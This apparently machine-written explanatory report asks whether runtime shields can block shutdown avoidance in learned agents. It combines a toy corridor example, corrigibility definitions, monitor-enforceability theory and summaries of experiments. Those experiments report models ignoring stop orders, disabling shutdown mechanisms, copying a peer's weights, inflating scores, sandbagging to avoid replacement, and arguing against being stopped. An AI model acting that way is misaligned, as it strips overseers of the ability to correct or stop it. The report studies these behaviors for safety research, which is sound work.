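# Can runtime shields reliably forbid shutdown-avoiding behavior in learned agents?

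## What a runtime shield is and why an agent might avoid shutdown

A runtime shield is a component that sits between a learned agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes and blocks or replaces any that could lead to a forbidden outcome. The idea comes from work on control software. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues adapted it to agents that learn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), and researchers have since tried it in computer games, robotics and autonomous driving.

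In most of that work, the shield forbids a crash or something similar. Here, it would have to forbid shutdown avoidance, which is any behavior that lowers the chance that someone orders an authorized shutdown or that the order takes effect. The concern has some empirical support. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven current models and found that none complied fully in every scenario.

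### Agents, rewards and models

An agent is a system that repeatedly observes its environment and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses. A learned agent acquires its policy through training instead of having it written by hand, and the policy is usually a neural network. In reinforcement learning, the form of training most relevant here, the agent receives a numerical reward after each action, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. This requires exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences the agent has not yet encountered, and some of those consequences may be harmful.

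The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities (for each state and action, the chance of each possible next state) and a reward function. "Markov" means that the model assumes the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything about the past that still matters. The agent's objective is to maximize the expected return. The return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and so on are the successive rewards and the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The objective doesn't include the agent's survival or the wishes of the people who run the system unless someone writes them into the reward.

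A world model is a learned substitute for the true transition probabilities, which designers rarely know. According to the survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), it usually takes the current state or observation and an action, and predicts the next state or a sequence of later ones. A policy instead maps observations and goals to actions, and *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) counts it as part of a world model only if it explicitly predicts what will happen. A program that generates convincing video is not necessarily a world model either. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a predicted future can look plausible even if the model has failed to capture the effects of the robot's actions. A shield needs accurate predictions of those effects.

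### The corridor

In a simple example, a robot drives along a corridor from a start to a junction, then to a checkpoint, and on to a goal, where it receives a reward of 1. At the checkpoint, the operators command it to stop half the time, and a stopped robot receives no further reward. The command travels along a cable called the stop line. If something has cut the line, the command never arrives and the robot drives on.

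A slippery ramp leads off the junction, with a parcel worth 0.1 on it. On each visit, the robot has a 20% chance of sliding into a lever that cuts the line; otherwise the line stays intact. In either case, the robot keeps the parcel and returns to the junction. Rewards are not discounted (γ = 1), and driving carries no penalty.

| Where the robot is | What it does | What follows | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
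| Start | Drives on | Junction | 0 |
| Junction | Takes the ramp | Back to the junction; 20% chance of a cut line | 0.1 on the first visit, then 0 |
| Junction | Drives on | Checkpoint | 0 |
| Checkpoint, line intact | Tries to drive on | 50% goal, 50% permanent stop | 1 at the goal, 0 if stopped |
| Checkpoint, line cut | Drives on | Goal | 1 |

To be Markov, the state must record the robot's position, whether the parcel is still on the ramp, and whether the line is intact, because the checkpoint works differently once the line is cut. From the junction, the route through the checkpoint is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 if the line is intact and 1 if it is cut.

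The example closely resembles a test environment for learning agents in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In that environment, the shorter path to the goal crosses a tile that interrupts the agent with 50% probability, and a button on a longer path disables the interruption. The button has no other use, but the lever in the corridor is next to something the robot has a legitimate reason to fetch, so a trip up the ramp can be an ordinary errand with a bad side effect. An observer who sees only the trip cannot tell whether the robot made it to run the errand or to avoid shutdown.

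### Why a shutdown costs the agent reward

The reward function rewards the robot only for the parcel and the goal, but a stopped robot cannot reach the goal, so a policy that makes stops less effective will score higher. One trip up the ramp followed by the checkpoint has an expected reward of 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7, compared with 0.5 for driving straight on. The parcel accounts for half of this 0.2 gain. The other 0.1 is the 20% chance of cutting the line multiplied by the 0.5 that a cut line adds, and it remains when the parcel is gone. The optimal policy is therefore to keep going up the ramp, even when it is empty, until the robot slides and cuts the line (five visits on average), and then to drive to the goal, for an expected total of 1.1. A penalty of more than 0.1 per visit would remove the incentive to go up the empty ramp, but the robot would still have a reason to cut the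 line if it found a way with a smaller penalty.

This instrumental argument for shutdown avoidance requires no built-in survival instinct, because staying on is a means to almost any end. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) traces it to the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro and repeats Stuart Russell's version, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The paper's own model, a game between a human with an off switch and a robot that can disable it, helps explain why the motive is so strong in the corridor. If the human lets an action of value U go ahead with a fixed probability p, leaving the switch alone is worth pU and disabling it is worth U. In the corridor, the operators stop the robot on what is, from its side, a coin flip, regardless of whether its errand is worth doing, and the two values are 0.5 and 1. Leaving the switch alone becomes the better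 choice if the human stops the robot only when its action would do harm, and the robot aims at the human's benefit but is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

An agent can also learn to avoid shutdown by trial and error, without reasoning about switches. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) describes a simulation in which an agent earned reward for staying on a blue cell, and people could use a red button to move it away. During training, the agent learned to leave the cell, disable the button and return. Its total reward was 9,945, slightly below the theoretical maximum because of the reward it lost by making the trip.

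Researchers dispute how far this generalizes. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem about environments in which shutdown is a state that leads only back to itself. For any reward function, most ways of shuffling its rewards among the states place the best available future somewhere other than shutdown, because shutdown offers one future and the rest of the environment offers many. In this sense, most reward functions make it optimal to stay on and keep options open.

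The theorem concerns optimal policies, and training need not produce one. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, extended the result to trained agents in a new situation. They suppose that training picks the agent's goal at random from all the goals that fit the rewards it received. If the agent can then either shut down or go on to n states that it could keep revisiting, at least n/(n + 1) of those goals lead it to avoid shutdown, or at least 90% with nine such states. The proof depends heavily on its assumptions: that the agent learns a goal at all, that rewards are never negative, that later rewards count for nearly as much as early ones, and that the new situation leads to no state the agent saw in training.

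The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that such counts predict much. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting method, most reward functions then favor entering the network. The result depends on how the modeler represents shutdown, and an agent acts on the reward function it has, not on shuffled versions of it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an agent may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and that self-preservation can serve one goal while damaging another.

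These are good objections to a claim about agents in general, but they do not apply to the corridor, where we know the reward function and can calculate that the agent gets more reward with the line cut. The case for a shield rests only on the weaker claim that some ordinary-looking reward functions give an agent a motive to avoid shutdown, and that a designer may not notice that theirs is one of them.

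### Where the shield sits

Without a shield, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a new state and a reward. A shield can act in this loop either before or after the agent chooses an action. In post-shielding, the robot at the junction proposes the ramp, and the shield sends it to the checkpoint instead. In pre-shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions that omits the ramp. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) discusses the trade-offs. Pre-shielding is simple if the learning algorithm accepts a list of forbidden actions, but awkward otherwise. Post-shielding is generally easy to add, even to an agent that has finished training, but it can disturb learning because the agent receives a reward for an action it did not choose.

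Either way, the shield treats the policy as a black box, as *Follow the STARs* (2025) puts it, so it works without any account of what happens inside the network. But it has to act early. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before the edge. In the corridor, the shield has to intervene at the junction, since a robot already on the ramp may slide whatever it does next. The shield uses a safety rule and a model of the environment to work out when to intervene, and its guarantee is only as good as those two things. If the model leaves out the lever, the shield will let the robot up the ramp every time. With a correct model, it should interfere only with actions that endanger the line.

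Designers can also train an agent to behave. They can subtract reward whenever the robot hits the lever, or add a separate cost that training has to keep low. Both methods change what the policy tends to do, but neither blocks an action, and Könighofer and colleagues note that an agent trained with penalties may still choose an unsafe one. The shield has to stay in place after training for the same reason. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions can remain in the final policy even when the agent receives a punishment for each action the shield overrules.

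An alarm watches the same events as a shield but only reports them. A lamp that lights up when the line fails is useful to the operators, but not if they see it only as the robot rolls past the checkpoint. A runtime monitor is any component that watches a running system and judges its behavior. Alarms and shields are both runtime monitors, but only a shield can veto an action.

The shield is also separate from the stop mechanism, which consists of the line, the operators, and whatever in the robot obeys their command. The stop mechanism decides when the robot should stop and stops it, while the shield keeps the robot from interfering with the people and equipment involved. Either can fail while the other works. Even a shield that never errs is of little use if the cable is faulty. The corridor would not need a shield if no lever could cut the cable.

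Whether a shield can do this job reliably depends first on what it must forbid. In the corridor, it must forbid cutting the line, but an agent that talks to its operators might also persuade them never to give the order. A monitor may not be able to forbid such persuasion, because it sees only what has happened so far and controls only the agent's side of events. The corridor also comes with a known 20% and a line whose condition anyone can check. Elsewhere, a shield may have to get both from learned models, which may not be good enough to support a guarantee. The agent may also adapt. A shield that closes the ramp holds the robot to 0.5 when 1.1 was available, and the veto does not remove that difference. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, found that some learning algorithms ignore such interventions completely, while others produce policies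 that try to get around them.

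## What counts as avoiding shutdown, and what current models do

A shield needs a rule to enforce, but published definitions of shutdown avoidance differ in what they forbid. Some are based on what an agent tries to do, and others on what happens as a result. They also differ in how they treat delays in shutdown and copies of the agent.

### Published definitions

Most definitions go back to a 2015 paper in which Nate Soares and colleagues described a "corrigible" agent, one that accepts correction from outside. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, start from that paper's four conditions. The agent must at least tolerate, and preferably assist, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It must not attempt to manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button when they break, or at least report the damage. It must preserve the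 programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down even as it modifies itself or creates new systems, so any agent it builds must also be corrigible. By this standard, the robot in the corridor would be at fault if it noticed a frayed stop line and drove past without telling anyone.

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) requires less. The agent should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, should not try to prevent or cause the press, and should otherwise pursue its goals competently. This definition leaves out repairs and new agents, although Thornley lists copying itself to new servers among the ways an agent might prevent shutdown. In the accompanying formal model, an agent that leaves the button alone expects someone to press it with probability g. Trying to prevent the press lowers this probability to f, and trying to cause it raises it to h, with 0 ≤ f < g < h ≤ 1. Pressing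 the button shuts the agent down immediately, so the model treats the order to stop and its effect as one event. In the corridor, these are separate events, because cutting the line leaves the probability of an order unchanged but reduces to 0 the probability that the robot stops.

Thorstad changes Thornley's version in three ways. Any request to shut down counts, with or without a button. The requirement applies only in circumstances that the definition must name. And the agent may cause a shutdown request, because it could be good for an agent to encourage its operators to stop it when its actions would lead to catastrophe. Since Thorstad's subject is existential risk, the relevant circumstances are those in which the agent's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Under that restriction, a shield would have almost nothing to block, because the robot in the corridor could cut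 its line on every run without breaking the rule. Dropping the ban on causing shutdown does much less harm, because an agent that keeps getting itself switched off is of little use but does not keep running against anyone's wishes.

Carey and Everitt give the most exact definition, which they call shutdown instructability. Write H = 0 for a human's request to shut down, S = 0 for the event that the agent and any subagents it has created have shut down, and U for the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. An agent must then meet three conditions:

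- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If someone makes the request, everything shuts down.
- Vigilance: the agent's behavior must leave the human in a position to request shutdown whenever, on the information the human has, stopping is better in expectation than going on, and the human must in fact do so.
- Caution: E[U given shutdown] ≥ 0. Shutting the agent down must not be expected to leave the human worse off than neutral.

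The "do" in the first condition means that we imagine someone making the request in any situation, even one where nobody would have made it. Without the "do", an agent that talked its operators out of ever ordering a stop would count as perfectly obedient, because it would have no orders to disobey. A robot with a cut line fails the condition even on a run where the operators let it pass. Caution closes another loophole, in which an agent makes itself indispensable, for example by taking over a building's ventilation, so that no sensible person would switch it off.

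Together, the conditions guarantee that the agent does no harm in expectation. Whenever stopping is better than continuing, a vigilant human asks the agent to stop, and an obedient agent does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected outcome is therefore never worse than that of an immediate shutdown, and caution ensures that such a shutdown is at least neutral. The guarantee still allows some manipulation. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent might cure cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power.

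Carey and Everitt also point out that their definition concerns behavior and its consequences, whereas the 2015 conditions partly concern intentions (the agent must not "attempt" to deceive). Behavior is easier to test because a tester doesn't need access to the agent's internals. A shield also has to work without that access. But it has no access to the human's utility function either, so it cannot simply adopt vigilance and caution as its rules.

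A looser definition, in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024), allows an agent to resist for a time, even by improperly influencing the decision to shut it down, as long as it shuts down later. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, counting as self-preservation any behavior that prevents, delays or reverses the agent's own shutdown, replacement, restriction or retraining, whatever the reason.

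### Four kinds of avoidance

Shutdown avoidance comes in four kinds. An agent can ignore a stop order, as the robot would if it received the command and kept rolling. It can disable the stop mechanism, as cutting the line does. It can influence the decision to stop it, for instance by sending the operators a false report. Or it can continue the task through a copy, a successor or some other process. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot that, when told to stop, opens a new chat window and continues the conversation there.

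Cases where an agent blocks shutdown by accident are harder to classify. Suppose a robot shuts a door to keep a room warm, and the only stop button is on the other side. A definition based on what the agent tries to do would excuse the robot. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, discusses a similar case, in which an agent builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient spot, which is on top of its only shutdown button. Thornley calls this accidental resistance, because the agent would have left a button alone anywhere else, and recommends having several ways to shut an agent down, so that it is extremely unlikely to block them all by chance. Under Carey and Everitt's definition, the robot is at fault, at least if the need for a stop arises, because people who cannot reach the button cannot request one. This definition suits a shield better, because a shield can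 detect that the door is closed and the button is out of reach, but not why. Closing the door therefore counts as disabling the stop mechanism. A shield that applies this rule will sometimes leave the room cold, but adding a second button would fix that.

An agent that openly argues against being stopped is harder to classify. Thornley's ban on trying to prevent the button press seems to cover argument, while the 2015 conditions forbid only manipulation and deception. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) classes pleading, arguing and asking for a delay as resistance, and contrasts them with graceful acceptance, such as cooperating with a handover. But operators may well want to hear that a stop right now would leave a valve open. Taken literally, the definition of avoidance used here also covers behavior that operators want, since it includes an agent that avoids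 shutdown by doing its job well. Thornley distinguishes manipulating the user, which counts as resisting shutdown, from satisfying the user, which does not, and concludes that what counts depends partly on what people prefer. This report therefore counts threats, deception and manipulation as avoidance when they are used to influence the decision, but excludes good work and accurate information, even if they make a stop less likely. Persistent pleading is a borderline case. The experiments below generally count it as resistance, so some of their rates include speech that operators might have welcomed.

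If operators announce a stop for five o'clock and a robot works faster to finish by then, it is not avoiding shutdown. But once the order to stop has arrived, hurrying to finish means ignoring it. Biyani and colleagues recorded a clear case in ShutdownMod. After a message told the model Kimi K3 that it had used 95% of its budget and must terminate immediately, it wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget." This would not count as avoidance under the looser definition, which permits temporary resistance. It would count for Carey and Everitt, who treat each moment at which an agent could shut down as a separate shutdown problem. The stricter view makes more sense for a shield, because the one step an agent takes before stopping may be the step the operators wanted to prevent.

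### How often models do it

The experiments mostly use large language models, which learn from text and can act as agents when given tools. In *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) tested whether such models disable a stop mechanism. They ran more than 100,000 trials of a simple task on thirteen models. According to Thorstad's summary, the task was a series of math problems, and partway through, the model saw a notice that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model that still went on to answer more problems counted as resisting. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials.

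When the user's message included an instruction to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of trials after a clarification that the instruction held even if the task was unfinished, but in only 2% when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The highest rate of resistance in the whole experiment despite an explicit instruction not to interfere was 97% (95% confidence interval 96–98%). Schlatter and colleagues were surprised to find that models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.

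Palisade Research's *Technical Report* describes a physical version, in which a language model controlled a robot dog assigned to patrol a room containing a large red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, here too by disabling the stop mechanism. The exact 95% intervals are 7% to 65% and 42% to 62%, respectively, so ten trials are too few to show whether using a real robot makes a difference. Instructions to allow shutdown reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it in simulation.

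ShutdownMod measures only whether agents ignore a stop order. Biyani and colleagues took recordings of agents doing software tasks, inserted an order to stop at various points, and recorded what each model did next. They planned 63,000 tests, covering seven models, three sets of 50 tasks or sessions, six wordings of the order and ten insertion points. Agents could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from their operator. Overall, agents failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench Verified (repairs to existing software), 3.6% on Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and 1.4% on SWE-chat (recorded sessions with real developers). The table gives the Terminal-Bench results, along with results from a separate set of 300 tests per model without the signature check and another set in which a false stop order appeared in the data the agent was reading.

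| Model | Did not comply, signature check available (95% interval) | Did not comply, no check (95% interval) | Obeyed a false order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% (9.5–13.9) | 47.5% (42.3–52.7) | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% (6.3–10.9) | 6.7% (4.3–9.3) | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% (3.2–4.8) | 29.1% (24.4–33.8) | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% (0.6–1.7) | 4.0% (2.0–6.4) | 26 of 32 |
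| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% (0.2–0.8) | 7.3% (4.7–10.0) | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% (0.0–0.8) | 3.7% (1.7–6.0) | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% (0.0–0.0) | 23.0% (17.3–29.3) | 1 of 32 |

The last column shows why the definition of shutdown avoidance includes the word "authorized". An agent that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely disobeyed real orders, but it also obeyed most of the false ones. The zeros for Fable 5 do not prove that its true rate is zero, because this method of calculating intervals always gives a width of zero when no failures are observed.

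The table also understates how often agents failed to stop. It counts only responses that postponed or refused the stop or went on with the task, so it omits responses that did none of these but also didn't register a stop. DeepSeek V4 Pro registered a stop in only 71.5% of the tests with a signature check, and Qwen in 73.9%. Without the signature check, in 385 of the 502 non-compliant responses on the two benchmarks, the agent carried on working without registering a postponement or a refusal. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulated its operator into never ordering a stop would get a perfect score.

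Some of the evidence on the other two kinds comes from an experiment on models that protect other models, run by Dawn Song's group at Berkeley and colleagues at UC Santa Cruz and reported in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026). One model had to grade another or manage its files, and doing the job faithfully would lead to the other model's shutdown. All seven models tested protected the other model at significant rates, though nothing in their prompts asked them to. Some inflated its scores, which influences the decision to stop it. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the other model's shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when the two had a history of working well together. In up to 97% of trials, Gemini 3 Pro copied the other model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behavior) to a different server, which would allow it to continue by other means.

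These figures show that models can do such things, but the shutdown at stake was not their own. In the same experiment, Gemini 3 Pro also disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials on average when another model was present, and in 1% when it was alone.

SurvAIval, published in November 2026, covers all four kinds and has the most recent figures for individual models. A simulated human gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to accept shutdown, pass its work to a replacement or report its own fault. Two language models judge the conversation, and fixed rules check the agent's tool-use record for the required step. Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation in 26.4%, and in 70% of those episodes the required step never happened. On episodes not used to tune it, the main judge's agreement with human labels was κ = 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement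 and 0 is chance level.

Zhang and colleagues divide the behavior into four forms, which can occur together and fit the four kinds fairly well. In 72% of the self-preserving episodes, the agent tried to influence the decision by arguing or pleading. In 61% it delayed, which in most cases amounts to ignoring the order. In 36% it acted covertly, for example by filing a selective report (influencing the decision) or falsely claiming to have taken a step (ignoring the order). In 19% of the self-preserving episodes, or about 5% of all episodes, it acted directly on the mechanism that would remove it, which includes disabling the mechanism and copying itself.

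The 26.4% figure covers more than shutdown avoidance. The scenarios also include retraining and restrictions, and agents resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when they had to give up access or computing power. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle. The figure also includes agents that handed the decision back to the human, as Claude Haiku 5.5 did in 43% of its cases. Zhang and colleagues count this as delay because the human had delegated the decision, but it hardly lets the agent escape its operators' control.

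Rates varied from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 had the next-lowest rates after Argon, and neither acted covertly or interfered with the mechanism in any of its cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro, despite its 64% rate here, stopped almost every time in ShutdownMod. ShutdownMod delivers a plain order in the middle of an errand, while most SurvAIval scenarios leave it to the agent to carry out a step that will delete it permanently. A low score on one test is evidently weak evidence of a low score on the other.

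It also matters who has to carry out the stop. In twelve of the scenarios, the researchers compared a version in which the agent had to carry out the stop itself with one in which the stop would happen unless the agent prevented it. Agents resisted slightly more often in the second version (35% of episodes against 30%), but the share of all episodes in which they resisted and the stop did not happen fell by 8 percentage points, from 24% (95% interval for the fall, 3 to 13 points). An agent that must carry out the stop itself can resist by doing nothing, whereas disabling a scheduled shutdown requires a deliberate action, which a shield can block.

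### Self-preservation, confusion or artifact

Researchers mostly accept these counts but disagree about how to interpret them. A shield must block a forbidden action whatever its cause, but the cause affects how often the action will occur in ordinary use and whether clearer instructions would prevent it.

The models may have resisted shutdown because they misunderstood their orders. Thorstad observes that the models in the math experiment had a task to complete and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team told three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Thorstad adds that the experiment involved a single task with no significant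 harm at stake, and that the resistance came largely from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4.

Another Google DeepMind study, from March 2026, reached a similar conclusion about experiments in which models had schemed or resorted to blackmail to avoid shutdown. Kahn reports that the behavior came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. It dropped to almost nothing without such language, which businesses almost never use. Song replied that her group's prompts contained none of it. That is a good answer for the cases where models protected other models, but the 1% rate for Gemini 3 Pro on its own is what one would expect from the DeepMind result. Song's group does not know why the models protected each other. Its suggestions include role-playing, imitation of patterns in the training data, safety training that taught too broad an idea of harm, and a genuine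 motive to preserve other models.

ShutdownMod gives some support to the view that confusion explains some non-compliance. Removing the signature check raised non-compliance for every model on at least one benchmark, and even with the check available, 38.6% of the non-compliant responses on Terminal-Bench called the order suspicious. On SWE-chat, 18.5% accepted the stop in words but selected the command to postpone it, which looks like a misunderstanding of the controls. But doubt about the order cannot explain all the non-compliance. In 60.8% of the non-compliant responses on SWE-chat, the agent had already received confirmation that the order was genuine, and in about a quarter the stated reason was that the task came first, which fits the instrumental argument for avoiding shutdown.

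To find out whom the behavior protects, Zhang and colleagues built pairs of scenarios that call for the same decision but differ in who would be harmed. In one pair, agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences (p = 0.004). In another, a coding agent had to uninstall itself and delete its memory. It resisted in 10% of episodes ordinarily, and in 54% when the memory held a free clinic's only copy of its notes. So agents sometimes act to protect themselves and sometimes to protect other people, and an overall rate combines the two. When a restriction replaced permanent deletion, agents cited their own fate in 3% of all episodes, down from 10%, but still cited the task in 12%.

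The results could also be artifacts, if models recognize a test and behave differently in it. In ShutdownMod, two outside language models estimated how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their estimates averaged 0.975 for the Terminal-Bench transcripts and 0.788 for the SWE-chat transcripts, close to the 0.807 for genuine deployment records. The low but nonzero rates on SWE-chat are therefore harder to dismiss. In at least 95% of their SurvAIval episodes, Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 27B wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested, yet the judge still found self-preservation in 29% and 48% of their episodes, respectively. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68% to 60%. The simulated human's behavior may distort the results more than test recognition does. In the twelve hand-written scenarios, the simulated human stops responding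 after handing over the decision, whereas a real operator who saw an agent stalling would probably repeat the order.

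## Which prohibitions a runtime monitor can enforce

A runtime monitor has to decide on each action using only what has happened so far in the current run. This is enough to enforce some rules against shutdown avoidance. Other rules depend on what happens later or on what would have happened in other runs, and no such monitor can enforce them exactly, however good its sensors.

### Safety and liveness

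A trace is the sequence of states or actions in one run. For convenience, we treat every trace as infinite by repeating the final state of any run that ends. A rule divides traces into those that obey it and those that break it. (Security researchers call such a rule a policy, which is unrelated to an agent's policy.) A prefix is the part of a trace up to some point, and it is a bad prefix if every possible continuation breaks the rule.

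*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the standard definitions of two kinds of rule. Let P be the set of traces that obey a given rule, and let σᵢ be the first i states of a trace σ.

- Safety: if σ is not in P, there is some i such that σᵢ followed by β is not in P, for every continuation β.
- Liveness: for every finite prefix α, there is a continuation β such that α followed by β is in P.

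So every violation of a safety property has a bad prefix, while a liveness property has no bad prefixes at all.

"Never cut the stop line" is a safety property. The bad prefix ends when the line is cut, and repairing the line later does not undo the violation. "Halt within k steps of the order" is also a safety property, because a run in which the robot is still running k steps after the order is a bad prefix. "Halt eventually" is a liveness property. A robot that has ignored an order for a thousand steps may still stop at the next step, so an observer can never say that it has broken the rule. The looser definition in the previous section, which permits temporary resistance, has this form.

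Alpern and Schneider also proved that every rule about single traces is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. A monitor can sometimes enforce the safety property and leave the liveness property to other means. For example, if the rule is "never cut the line, and halt eventually", the monitor could prevent the agent from cutting the line.

### Monitors that stop the agent

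Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor checks one run at a time, so the rule must be one that each run obeys or breaks by itself. The monitor also can't rely on future steps. If it allowed a forbidden prefix because a later step could make the run acceptable, the program might stop before taking that step. Any prefix that the monitor rejects must therefore stay rejected however the run continues. The monitor must also reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps, or it would never act. Rules that meet all these conditions are safety properties, so monitors of this type can enforce only those.

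The monitor can be a small state machine that runs alongside the program. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which needs two states, "no file read" and "file read". A stop order can be enforced the same way. The machine accepts every permitted action until the order arrives, then accepts only halting. If the agent may take k more steps before halting, the machine also needs a counter.

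Not every safety property is enforceable, because some depend on events a monitor can't control. Schneider's example is a limit on how long a user may have to wait for a resource. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in execution steps by stopping the program before it exceeds the limit, but it can't enforce one measured in seconds, because it can't stop time from passing. In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues account for this by separating actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

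A deadline in seconds is less of a problem for shutdown, because the shield can halt the robot just before time runs out. This will sometimes halt a robot that was about to stop by itself, but that hardly matters. The slide on the ramp is harder to handle. "Never cut the line" is a safety property, but the shield can only block the robot from going onto the ramp, not from sliding once it is there, so it has to enforce the stricter rule "stay off the ramp".

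Two further requirements are hard to meet. The agent must not be able to alter the monitor's code or memory, and the terms in the rule must cover everything they are meant to cover. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them hard to find, and a rule against sending works only if its definition of "send" includes them all. Similarly, if a robot could disable the stop line by draining the receiver's battery, a rule against cutting the line must cover that too.

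### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, describe a monitor that can suppress individual actions and insert new ones, as well as terminate a run. They judge it by whether it is sound (its output always obeys the rule) and transparent (it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule). Without the transparency requirement, enforcement would be trivial, because a monitor that blocks every action never lets a forbidden one through.

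In 2005, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker proved in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that an edit automaton can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. The monitor stores each action but lets the program continue as if the action had been carried out, then releases the stored actions once the sequence as a whole becomes legal. If the sequence never becomes legal, the actions never take effect. One rule a monitor can enforce this way is that a program that does anything at all must eventually perform an audit.

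The method works for renewal properties, which are rules that an infinite run obeys exactly when infinitely many of its prefixes do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties, but termination is not. A run that goes on forever breaks the rule "terminate", yet each of its prefixes would obey the rule if the program stopped there, so there is never a point at which the rule requires the monitor to withhold an action.

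The method also assumes that the monitor can hold an action back without changing its effect. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an e-mail, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to send it. Their earlier report covers the case where any delay matters, so the monitor must pass on each action of a legal run before it considers the next. They proved that in this case, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, the monitor can enforce only safety properties, even if it can suppress and insert actions. Delay usually matters for agents because they need the result of one action to choose the next, and some actions, such as a robot going up a ramp, cannot be done provisionally.

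### When actions cannot be undone

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this theory to language-model agents that send e-mail, move money and edit files. Its monitor, called a gate, is a shield that cannot take back an action it has allowed. The gate can look up certain facts about an action, such as whether the recipient is on an approved list. Theorem 1 assumes that these lookups are always correct, so judges that can make mistakes need separate treatment.

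The theorem covers any rule that at least one trace obeys. A deterministic shield of a given type can enforce such a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine of that type can recognize the rule's good prefixes, meaning those that are not bad. These machines are finite-state machines with some extra memory for data and counters. For shields that may run any program, the second condition is instead that some program using the same lookups can decide whether a prefix is good.

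For one direction of the proof, we construct a shield that runs the recognizer and blocks exactly those actions that would turn a good prefix into a bad one. For the other direction, suppose that a shield enforces a rule that is not a safety property. Then some forbidden trace x has no bad prefix, so for every n there is a permitted trace that agrees with x for the first n actions. Now suppose an agent proposes the actions of x one at a time. The shield has to allow each action, because some permitted trace matches x up to and including that action, and transparency forbids any interference with a permitted trace. The shield therefore allows all of x, which is forbidden, so it is not sound.

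Ray's version of this last step contains a slip. Ray defines a shield as sound if the trace it lets through has no bad prefix, and x has no bad prefix. Taken literally, that definition means a shield that allows everything would enforce any liveness property. The proof works if soundness requires the whole trace to obey the rule, as it does for Ligatti and colleagues. The theorem then agrees with their result for monitors that cannot delay actions.

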